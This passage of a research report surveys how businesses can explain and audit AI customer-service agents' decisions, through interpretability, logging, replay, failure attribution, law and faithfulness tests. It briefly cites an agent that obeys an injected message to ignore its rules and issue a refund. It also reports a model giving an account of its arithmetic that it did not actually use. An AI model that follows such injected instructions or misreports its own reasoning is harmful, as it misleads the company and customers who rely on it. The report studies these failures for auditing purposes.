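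Highlighting suspicious tokens did help a model correct itself. People found unsupported content in 71% of a sample of 45 answers. The share fell to 62% when the model revised the answers after a general warning, and to 56% when the warning also identified those tokens.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to follow the steps between the prompt and the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a replacement model, which imitates parts of the original using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, software draws a graph of the active features and their effects on one another. The researchers then remove the parts with little influence, group similar features and label the groups.

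The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test the graph by changing the same features in the original model. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph included a step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

In another case, the researchers asked Claude for the sum of 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated that the total was somewhere near 92, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

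That explanation gives a correct way to do the sum, but the model did not use it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to calculate them through a separate process.

The method has serious limitations. It gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. It also doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, so a graph of the refused refund might show that the 30-day limit influenced the answer, but not why the model drew on that passage instead of another. Even when the method works, understanding a graph usually takes one to two hours, and further tests can take longer. Anthropic estimates a few hours of effort for prompts of only tens of words, which are far shorter than a typical customer conversation with its accompanying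 policies and order records.

### Running these methods in a business

All the internal methods need white-box access. The tracing software that Anthropic (2025) released works on open-weight models, so a retailer that rents Claude cannot use it to trace Claude's answers. The retailer could instead pass the answers through an open-weight model and apply a probe or RAGLens to that model. Obeso et al. and Xiong et al. each found that detectors built on one model can identify errors in another model's text. But a second model's activations, like its gradients, cannot show why the rented model wrote the answer.

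Probes need little extra computation, because a company that runs the model already has access to its activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes matched or beat AI judges at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The best results came from using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of requests to a larger model. However, probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, which could also be a problem in long support conversations.

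The engineering is harder because servers process requests in batches, and most research tools cannot match activations to requests. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) introduced an open-source library that does this and can stop an answer before the next token. Users have to supply their own probes, and the library supports only a narrow range of versions of vLLM, a common serving program.

When a company moves to a new model version, it needs a new autoencoder, a new selection of features and new labels, because sparse features do not transfer between models. Public autoencoders exist for some popular models, but Xiong and colleagues had to train their own for three of the models they studied. A company that uses a separate model for detection can keep it when the main model changes, though it should check that the detector still works on the new model's answers.

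There are few documented uses in production. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system at the Japanese technology company Rakuten that uses sparse features to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. The system runs on Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main model. On a combined measure of missed items and false alarms, it scored 96%, compared with 51% when the developers asked the same small model to find the data. It cost 10 to 500 times less than AI judges with similar performance. These figures come from Goodfire, which supplied the system and acknowledges that a smaller model trained specifically for the task did as well or better.

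Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse. Like Rakuten's system, these probes screen what users write and do not explain the model's answers. There appears to be no public account of a company using sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing to explain answers to customers or support workers.

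## Can a business explain an action or decision taken by its AI agent?

A company can log its model's inputs and outputs so that an engineer can reconstruct a refusal and rerun the case with changes. It can also leave the decision to fixed rules, which are much easier to explain.

### What the record must contain

To reconstruct the refused refund months later, the company needs at least these items:

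| Item | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact model that answered, and its temperature if the provider allows one |
| Instructions | The full text in force that day, including any rule about sale items |
| Conversation | Everything the customer wrote before the refusal |
| Retrieved passages | The policy text the assistant received, since the page may have changed |
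| Tool calls and results | The order lookup, with the purchase date and loyalty status it returned |
| Rule checks | Each rule that ran, its version and its result |
| Human approvals | Who approved or overrode the refusal, and when |
| Final message | The exact text the customer received |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a similar list. It lists the action the model proposed separately from the action the software carried out, because a spending limit, for example, might block a refund the model requested. It leaves out reasoning traces, partly because providers may forbid customers to log them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds waivers, which would show that someone had allowed an exception.

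Commercial products record some of this. *Transparency and explainability*, a help page from Unless, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, lists what the product records: the customer's message, the retrieved sources, the model, the answer and any procedures the agent ran. The list doesn't mention policy versions or human approvals.

Logs that contain only an agent's outputs are much less useful than full records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for the step at which each of 220 runs had gone wrong. One method found the right step in 30% of cases with full records, but in 17% without the inputs and the description of the system.

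Full records also create a privacy risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers because it can hold personal data from every case. A retailer can reduce this risk by masking card numbers, restricting access and setting a deletion date, but it can't reconstruct a case after deleting the record.

### From the record to the cause

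The log shows that the assistant fetched the policy and then refused. Its entries would be the same whether the assistant refused because of the rule about sale items or because of a 30-day limit learned in training. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished log. To support a claim about the cause, someone has to change the suspected part of the history and run the agent again.

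*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and sends the customer a friendly message. In the log, the refund call looks like the mistake, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

To replay a case, an engineer restores it to the moment before a chosen step, changes one item and lets the agent continue. The engineer runs both the changed and unchanged versions repeatedly. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this method to search results by deleting one document and keeping everything before that point identical.

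Replay can also help a business find which step to investigate. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses a refund because its search fetched last year's policy. If the business reruns the case from the search onward, the assistant refuses in 8 of 20 runs. If the business keeps last year's policy in place and reruns only the decision, the assistant refuses in all 20. The search was therefore the last step that could have changed the outcome.

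Repeating the earlier order lookup would also reduce the number of refusals, because the assistant would then have to search again. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose repetition still changes the outcome, instead of the step with the largest effect. So far, Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases with known causes.

Restoring a case exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The saved data were identical, but the software had not saved its place in the sequence of random numbers. Once it did, the copies behaved like the original run in all 24 states. Even before this fix, the restored copies behaved the same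 way as one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

None of these differences changed the final result, so an engineer who only wants to know whether the assistant refuses may not need an exact replay. An exact replay is usually impossible with a rented model anyway. Actions that changed something need extra care, because correcting an earlier message in the log does not restore an order the agent has already cancelled.

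### Finding the step that went wrong

The refund case has only a few steps, but some agents take dozens, and testing each step would require many runs. Finding the step that made a run fail is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this task, Who&When, with 184 failure logs from systems in which several AI agents work together on research questions. The paper defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

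Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models did poorly. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best for identifying the exact step was right in 14.2%.

Later results are better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traced how each error spread through a run before choosing the step to blame. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompted newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

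Two other studies used simulated customer service. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) turned the company's policy and the tools' specifications into checks, tested every step against them and gave the violations to a language model. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether the agent later repaired each error.

| Study | Failed runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 14.2% |
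| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, automatically built systems | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system with longer logs | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, automatically built systems | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system with longer logs | 39.3% |
| Barke and colleagues | 39 retail service runs | 42.7% |
| Qi and colleagues | 400 customer-service runs | 52.8% |

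Even the best methods miss the exact step about half the time. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of 63 logs and 28 longer logs. If so, one more correct answer on the longer logs would add almost four percentage points.

Qi and colleagues' work suggests why it is hard to find the step that caused an agent's failure. In a sample of 50 failed runs, they found more than seven errors per run, and the agent later repaired most of those that had not caused the failure. Their method did only slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 52.5% of the steps that caused failures when simply asked to identify them.

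The checks in AgentRx helped more. A language model without them found 29.9% of the steps in the retail runs. A cheaper version of the method, which writes all its checks at once, cost $0.18 per run, while a person needed about 20 minutes. In a third of the retail runs, the decisive problem was that the agent lacked information it needed from the customer. A retailer might fix this by having the agent ask another question.

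Accuracy figures can also mislead. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always blaming the last step for the failure was right 96% of the time on one set of retail runs, where agents often failed by leaving something out. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a step's position also reveals answers in Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, which its developers made by inserting one error into each of many successful runs.

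Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels altogether. Their tests take place in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. A model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The original agent then continues from there five times, and the score is

success rate after the new action − success rate after repeating the original action

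Of 13 models tested on 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were not statistically significant. In one 44-step run, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but failed because an email was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email near the end of the run, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Two others had the agent look up a particular order nine steps earlier, and it succeeded in three of five. Another model changed a refund amount, and the agent failed all five times, but it succeeded in three of five attempts when it repeated its original action instead.

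A failure can therefore have more than one step worth correcting, which a single label cannot show. It seems sensible for a company to have a model suggest two or three steps and then test each by replay.

The customer may want to know why the agent refused the refund even if the refusal was not a failure. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers specific questions about any action, such as which policy the agent relied on or where an order number came from. The system uses small open-weight models to read the agent's log and needs no access to the agent's own model. On logs that include customer-service conversations, it found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large model. The researchers note that it identifies the basis for an action in the visible log, which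 may differ from what caused the action inside the model.

### Letting fixed rules decide

So far, the assistant has read the policy and made the decision itself in free text. Alternatively, an ordinary program could make the decision, and the model would only work out what the customer wants, pass on the order number and write the message. The program would look up the purchase date, compare the 40 days since purchase with the 30-day limit and return a refusal with a reason code, such as "over 30 days".

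The reason code is a faithful explanation of the decision because the program used that rule to make it. The company can also work out counterfactuals without experiments. The same request would have succeeded up to day 30, and loyalty membership made no difference because no rule uses it. With a free-text agent, the company would need dozens of runs to support either statement, and the results would still be probabilities.

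*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a related design, in which a controlling layer reviews the agents' proposals. Whenever it rejects one, it logs the rule that the proposal would have broken.

Agents that follow explicit rules can also give shorter answers to narrower questions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies agents whose goals, conditions and preferences a programmer has written down. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. Asked why, it gives six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. Asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two reasons, that it has a card and that it prefers to use its own. A refund program could similarly explain why it refused a refund instead of offering store credit.

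The main loss is flexibility. If a customer's coat tears on day 35, a free-text agent might treat this as a complaint about quality, not a late return, while a program with only the 30-day rule would refuse it. Someone has to anticipate such cases and write rules for them, and each new rule makes a conflict between rules more likely.

The model can still make mistakes before and after the decision. If it records the torn coat as a change of mind, the program will apply the wrong rule. When the model writes the message, it may add a reason that the program didn't use. The company can prevent this second mistake by inserting a fixed sentence for each reason code and letting the model write only the rest. Rules are probably the better choice for refunds with clear limits, as long as the program sends unusual cases to a support worker.

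### What the law asks

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

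In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check (C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different personal data, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy.

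Most customer service probably falls outside these rules on automated decisions. Refusing a voluntary refund after 30 days is unlikely to affect someone significantly. Refusing a refund that the law guarantees, such as one for an online purchase cancelled within the EU's 14-day period, is less clearly outside the rules because it affects a legal right. A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a support worker clicks "approve". In *SCHUFA* (2023), the same court held that an automated credit score was itself a decision if a lender relied on it heavily. Article 15 also gives customers a right to a copy of their personal data, which applies to ordinary support conversations too.

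Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers ordinary customer service. Since 2 August 2026, it has required AI systems that interact with people to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require reasons for an answer or a refusal.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and relies on certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. Annex III does not include retail refunds. The article was also originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

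Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to request them. It generally has 30 days to notify the applicant. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, so citing "internal policy" or a low score is not enough. This duty may well apply when an AI assistant turns down a request for a store card or an instalment plan, but not when it refuses a refund, since that is not a refusal of credit.

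In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a wrong answer from the airline's customer service chatbot. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerns the accuracy of the chatbot's answer, not whether the airline explained it.

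These duties call for different methods:

| Duty | What could satisfy it | What would probably fall short |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, automated decisions | The rule and personal data used, with a tested counterfactual | A raw log, a heat map of the prompt or an untested self-explanation |
| AI Act, Article 50 | A clear notice at the start of the conversation | A notice in the terms of use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A log of what the AI and any person each did, with reasons from rules or replay | A general description of the model |
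| US credit refusals | Reason codes, or feature attribution for the model that scored the applicant | Reasons that a language model wrote afterwards |
| Accurate answers, as in *Moffatt* | Checking each statement against the current policy | A link to the right page beside a wrong answer |

Source attribution helps with the last of these, although a citation can look right and still fail to support the answer.

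A customer may ask for the reasons behind a free-text agent's decision months later, when the provider may have retired the model. The company could then no longer replay the case on the same system, but it could still look up the reason if it had been stored as a code.

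## How can one test whether an explanation is true to the system?

Researchers often propose ways to explain generative AI without checking whether the explanations are faithful. *Explainable Generative AI*, a review of 45 empirical studies by researchers at the University of Jyväskylä, found that many of the reported metrics measured the model's performance, such as its accuracy or hallucination rate, rather than the explanation. An assistant could answer 95% of refund questions correctly and still give false reasons every time. The review cites 13 studies for techniques that nobody had evaluated and 14 for evidence from informal observation. Its search ended in April 2025 and covered only peer-reviewed work, so it leaves out many newer tests.

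To test an explanation, a tester works out what the model should do if the explanation is true, then checks whether the model does it. The test usually has to be indirect because nobody has a list of the true causes inside a model to compare the explanation with.

### Removing the parts that scored highest

If the 30-day limit caused a refusal, removing the limit from the prompt should make the refusal less likely. Palikhe and colleagues describe two widely used measures based on this idea. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's support for its answer when the tester removes the highest-scoring parts of the input. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those parts. For generated text, the log-probability of the original answer can serve as the measure of support:

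comprehensiveness = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without the top parts)

sufficiency = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | top parts only)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

Suppose a refusal has a log-probability of −12. Removing the top-ranked sentence, which states the policy's 30-day limit, lowers it to −30, so comprehensiveness is 18 and the refusal becomes about 66 million times less likely. Removing a randomly chosen sentence instead lowers it to −14, which makes the refusal only about seven times less likely. This comparison is needed because almost any gap in a prompt lowers the log-probability a little. Averaging several random removals of similar length is safer, since one of them might remove something important. If the top-ranked sentence alone gives −15, sufficiency is 3, so that sentence accounts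 for most of the model's support for the refusal.

The amount of text removed also affects the result. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removes the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens in turn, so that the result does not depend on one cut-off. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) removes the same amount of text for each type of explanation it compares. Otherwise, a method that highlights whole sentences would look better than one that highlights single words simply because it removes more text.

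For models that return only text, Rezaee and colleagues generate new answers and check whether each one still implies the original statement. Suppose the assistant still refuses in 18 of 20 runs when given only the selected sentences, and in 4 of 20 when those sentences are removed. The faithfulness score is the difference between the two rates, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. They call the first rate sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. High sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good here, which reverses the usual convention, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which version the researchers used.

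Some checks are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have measured faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, such as checking whether an explanation's scores add up to the change in the model's output. Shapley values always add up, so SHAP passes this check by design.

A deletion test can also miss a passage that supports the answer if the model already knows what the passage says. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared how four attribution methods ranked the same passages before and after a model was trained on the same knowledge. With Llama 3 8B, the two rankings overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The paper treats this change in ranking as a failure because a passage supports the answer whether or not the model already knows its content. A lower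 score for a passage the model no longer needs might be correct for an engineer, since editing that passage would not change the answer, but it would mislead a support worker looking for evidence.

Trinh and colleagues also measure sufficiency and necessity by counting correct answers instead of using log-probabilities. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no documents, 80% with all of them, 76% with only the top-ranked ones and 64% with all except those. The full set of documents adds 40 points and the top-ranked ones alone add 36, so their sufficiency is 36/40, or 0.9. Removing them lowers accuracy by only 16 points, so their necessity is 16/40, or 0.4. High sufficiency with low necessity suggests that other documents contain the same information, as when a help page repeats the returns policy.

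### Predicting the effect of random removals

A deletion test mostly checks the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score, which *ContextCite* reports alongside the fall in log-probability, checks whether all the scores together predict what happens when the tester removes random sentences. After each random removal, the tester adds up the scores of the remaining sentences and records the log-probability of the answer. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the log-probabilities. It is 1 if the sums put every case in the right order and about 0 if they don't predict the order at all.

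Suppose an attribution method gives the policy limit a score of 18, the order date 10 and a delivery note 2:

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Actual log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Policy limit and order date | 28 | −14 |
| Policy limit and delivery note | 20 | −32 |
| Order date and delivery note | 12 | −30 |
| Delivery note only | 2 | −35 |

The scores put the middle two rows in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8. Removing the order date lowers the log-probability from −12 to −32, slightly more than removing the policy limit does, so the date should have ranked first. Removing only the top-ranked sentence would not have revealed this mistake. A real test needs many more selections than four. *ContextCite* scored lower on this measure when it rated single words, possibly because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

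### Stability, random models and planted causes

If an engineer generates an explanation again, or rewords the request without changing its meaning, the main reason given should usually stay the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run cannot establish whether a model's self-explanation is faithful, because the same input can produce different outputs. An engineer could therefore run the refund case 20 times and count how often the explanation gives the 30-day limit as the main reason.

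A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. If an assistant attributed every refusal to the 30-day limit, its explanations would be stable but wrong for many sale items. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) repeats a warning from earlier research against assuming that similar inputs must have similar explanations. If rewording a request turns a refusal into a refund, the explanation should change too.

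A model-randomisation check replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and recalculates the explanation. The random model has learned nothing, so if the explanation barely changes, it does not depend on what the original model learned. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes a related check, which uses models that have no real signal to learn from particular words or positions. If an attribution method still favours certain words or positions, the bias comes from the method. A company that rents its model cannot change the weights, so it needs a different check.

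One can plant a known cause and check whether the explanation reports it. In a test copy of the assistant, an engineer could add the rule "Refuse refunds on orders that contain a green item" and use only orders that otherwise qualify for a refund. If the assistant refuses 19 of 20 orders with a green item and 1 of 20 without, the engineer knows that the rule caused nearly all the refusals, and a faithful explanation of them should mention it. The engineer should also test orders that have no green item and are refused for being late, where an explanation that mentions the rule would be wrong.

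The planted rule should appear where the company keeps its real rules, since models report some influences less often when those influences come from a tool. Even then, an odd rule about green items stands out in the prompt, so a model that reports it may still fail to report ordinary causes, such as a habit learned in training, which does not appear in the prompt at all.

### Counterfactual simulatability

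Self-explanations may not include scores to test. They can instead be tested for counterfactual simulatability, which is whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's answers to altered questions. For example, a reader could use the 30-day explanation to predict the answer to a request made after 20 days, but not to one about a torn coat.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures this by precision and generality. Precision is the share of predictions based on an explanation that match the model's answers. Generality is how varied the cases are in which the explanation supports a prediction. For example, "I refused because this order was placed 40 days ago by customer 5512" might be precise, but it has low generality because it helps predict the model's answers for almost no other orders.

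Readers might guess correctly without an explanation, so the test needs a baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the reader sees the original question and answer and predicts the answer to an altered question, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

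If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 20 possible percentage points. A perfect score may be impossible because the model gives varying answers. Mayne and colleagues estimated a maximum gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and measured 36%.

Explanations written by other models provide a second baseline. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other families. In the other four families, the two gains differed by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Most of the gain therefore came from information that an outside model could supply. A positive gain is useful, but alone it is weak evidence that a model has reported anything about itself.

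The same test works for other kinds of explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predicting model access to three tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions about either of the two models studied. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

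*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes that a reader cannot predict the exact wording of a summary from an explanation but may be able to predict what it will include. For free-text outputs, a test can therefore use predictions about content, such as whether the assistant will refuse a refund, grant it or ask for more information.

The readers can be people or language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used both, with 50 original questions and seven altered versions of each. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a language model, which makes large tests practical. A model may extract more from an explanation than a customer would, so its success is weak evidence that the explanation helps customers.

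### The problem of unnatural prompts

The main objection to deletion tests, as to SHAP and LIME, is that they create prompts unlike real ones. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises this problem for sufficiency tests, which remove nearly all of the prompt. An assistant that receives only "The limit is 30 days" may ask what the customer wants, and an engineer would learn almost nothing about the original refusal from that reply.

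One solution is to train the model on incomplete inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effects of changes and that the model has learned to handle the kinds of change used in the test. Another solution is to train a new model without the removed information, but this would be far too expensive for a large language model. A company that rents its model cannot use either solution.

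A company can still compare the result with that of removing random text of the same length, or replace facts instead of deleting them. Mayne and colleagues took their altered cases from real datasets, and each differed from the original in at most two facts. A retailer could do the same with its order records, for example by pairing two orders that differ only in purchase date and loyalty status.

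Deletion tests also tend to favour methods that calculate their scores by deleting text, because the method and the test measure nearly the same thing. Tests that use a planted rule or predictions about realistic altered cases avoid this bias.

### Whether the metrics agree

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) found that different metrics can disagree about the same explanations. It introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the more faithful of two explanations the higher score. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than the other metrics tested. However, the paper used random scores as the unfaithful explanations, and these are easier to detect than a convincing but false reason.

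Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, set a harder test. They edited what a model believed, so that one version took Rihanna for a researcher and another took her for a lawyer. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is therefore faithful for one version and unfaithful for the other, and a good metric should score it accordingly. They ran four such tasks on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the lowest and highest diagnosticity across the eight tests for metrics that alter or examine written reasoning, where chance is 0.5:

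| Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the reasoning and see whether the answer stays the same | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Insert mistakes and see whether the answer changes | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Compare SHAP scores for the answer and for the reasoning | 0.32 | 0.94 |

No metric was clearly better than chance in all eight tests. Rewording was the most consistent, but its advantage was small. The 0.94 deserves little weight because it comes from a task in which the researchers' own check suggested that the edits had often failed.

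Simulatability scored very low, below 0.08, probably because it gave only yes-or-no results. Both explanations therefore often received the same score, and a tie counted as a failure. Yes-or-no versions of the other metrics also did much worse than versions with a continuous score. This form of simulatability also measured only whether the explanation helped to predict the original answer, so the result is little evidence of how well explanations help to predict answers to altered questions.

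Other checks have found similar problems. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested its metrics on two models that a separate criterion had already ranked. One metric clearly distinguished the models but ranked them in the wrong order. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. A company should therefore use more than one test and run them on its own cases.

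### Language models as judges

A language model asked to rate an explanation's faithfulness from only the answer and the explanation may rate plausibility instead, because it has no access to what caused the answer. The instructions can encourage this. For example, the judge prompt in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) defines faithfulness as matching the behaviour of the model being explained, but awards up to 4 points out of 10 for describing a plausible internal reason.

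Neither a model's judgment nor a person's impression is a safe test of whether an explanation is true to the system. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images, keeping the answers the same and varying only the explanations. Plausible explanations could mislead the judges, though the size of the effect differed between judges and datasets. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found no correlation between how plausible an explanation was and how well it let people predict the model's answers.

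*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) reports the most relevant test for refunds. Twenty language models explained denials based on exact rules, such as the denial of an application for public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. The model mentioned only the assets. That reason was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be denied again. In 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, changing the cited facts could not reverse the denial.

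Three AI judges rated these explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that named a rule behind the denial from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56. The judges did better when asked whether changing the facts in the explanation would get the request approved, with an AUROC of 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B.

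Both the question and the choice of judge matter. The good results also depend on exact rules, which let a capable judge work out what would happen. A judge has no such rules for an assistant that decides in free text, so it would be safer to have the judge use the explanation to predict what the assistant would do in altered cases, and then run those cases.

### A minimum set of tests

A company that can only send prompts and read answers can still run four tests. Running each version of 30 recent cases 20 times would be a reasonable start.

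| Test | Procedure | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Rerun the case and its explanation, with the original request and with a reworded one | The decision stays the same but the main reason changes |
| Replace | Change the fact or rule that the explanation names, then separately change an unrelated one | The named item has no more effect than the unrelated one |
| Plant | Add an invented rule that decides some cases and not others | The explanation omits the rule where it decided the case, or cites it where it did not |
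| Predict | Have readers predict altered cases with no explanation, with the system's own and with another model's | The system's own explanation does not improve the predictions |

The first two tests need four versions of each case and 20 runs per version, or 2,400 runs in total. When the refusal rate is near 50%, random variation alone can produce a difference of about 30 percentage points between two versions, so detecting a smaller effect in a single case takes more runs. Before rejecting an explanation, the engineer should also check that no other rule would have caused the same refusal.

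Passing all four tests would show that the explanations match the assistant's behaviour under the changes the company tried. It would not show how the model reached its decision internally or which training data led it to learn a rule, and it would not rule out a cause that nobody thought to change. The results are also averages. If explanations mention the planted rule in 90% of the cases where that rule determined the output, the company still cannot tell whether a particular customer received an explanation that omitted it. The company also has to repeat the tests if the provider updates the model.

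## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still leave a support worker unable to tell whether a refusal is right. The worker might ignore the explanation, misread it or assume the assistant is competent simply because it gave one. To test whether explanations help, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and record which ones they accept.

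In most of these experiments, the explanation is text that argues for the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" to mean any supporting detail that comes with an answer, whether or not it reflects how the model reached that answer. Support workers see much the same kind of text when an AI assistant adds its reasons to a draft.

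### Two rates

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it takes two rates:

acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted / all right answers

rejection of wrong answers = wrong answers rejected / all wrong answers

Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, so its rate is 100% minus the rejection rate.

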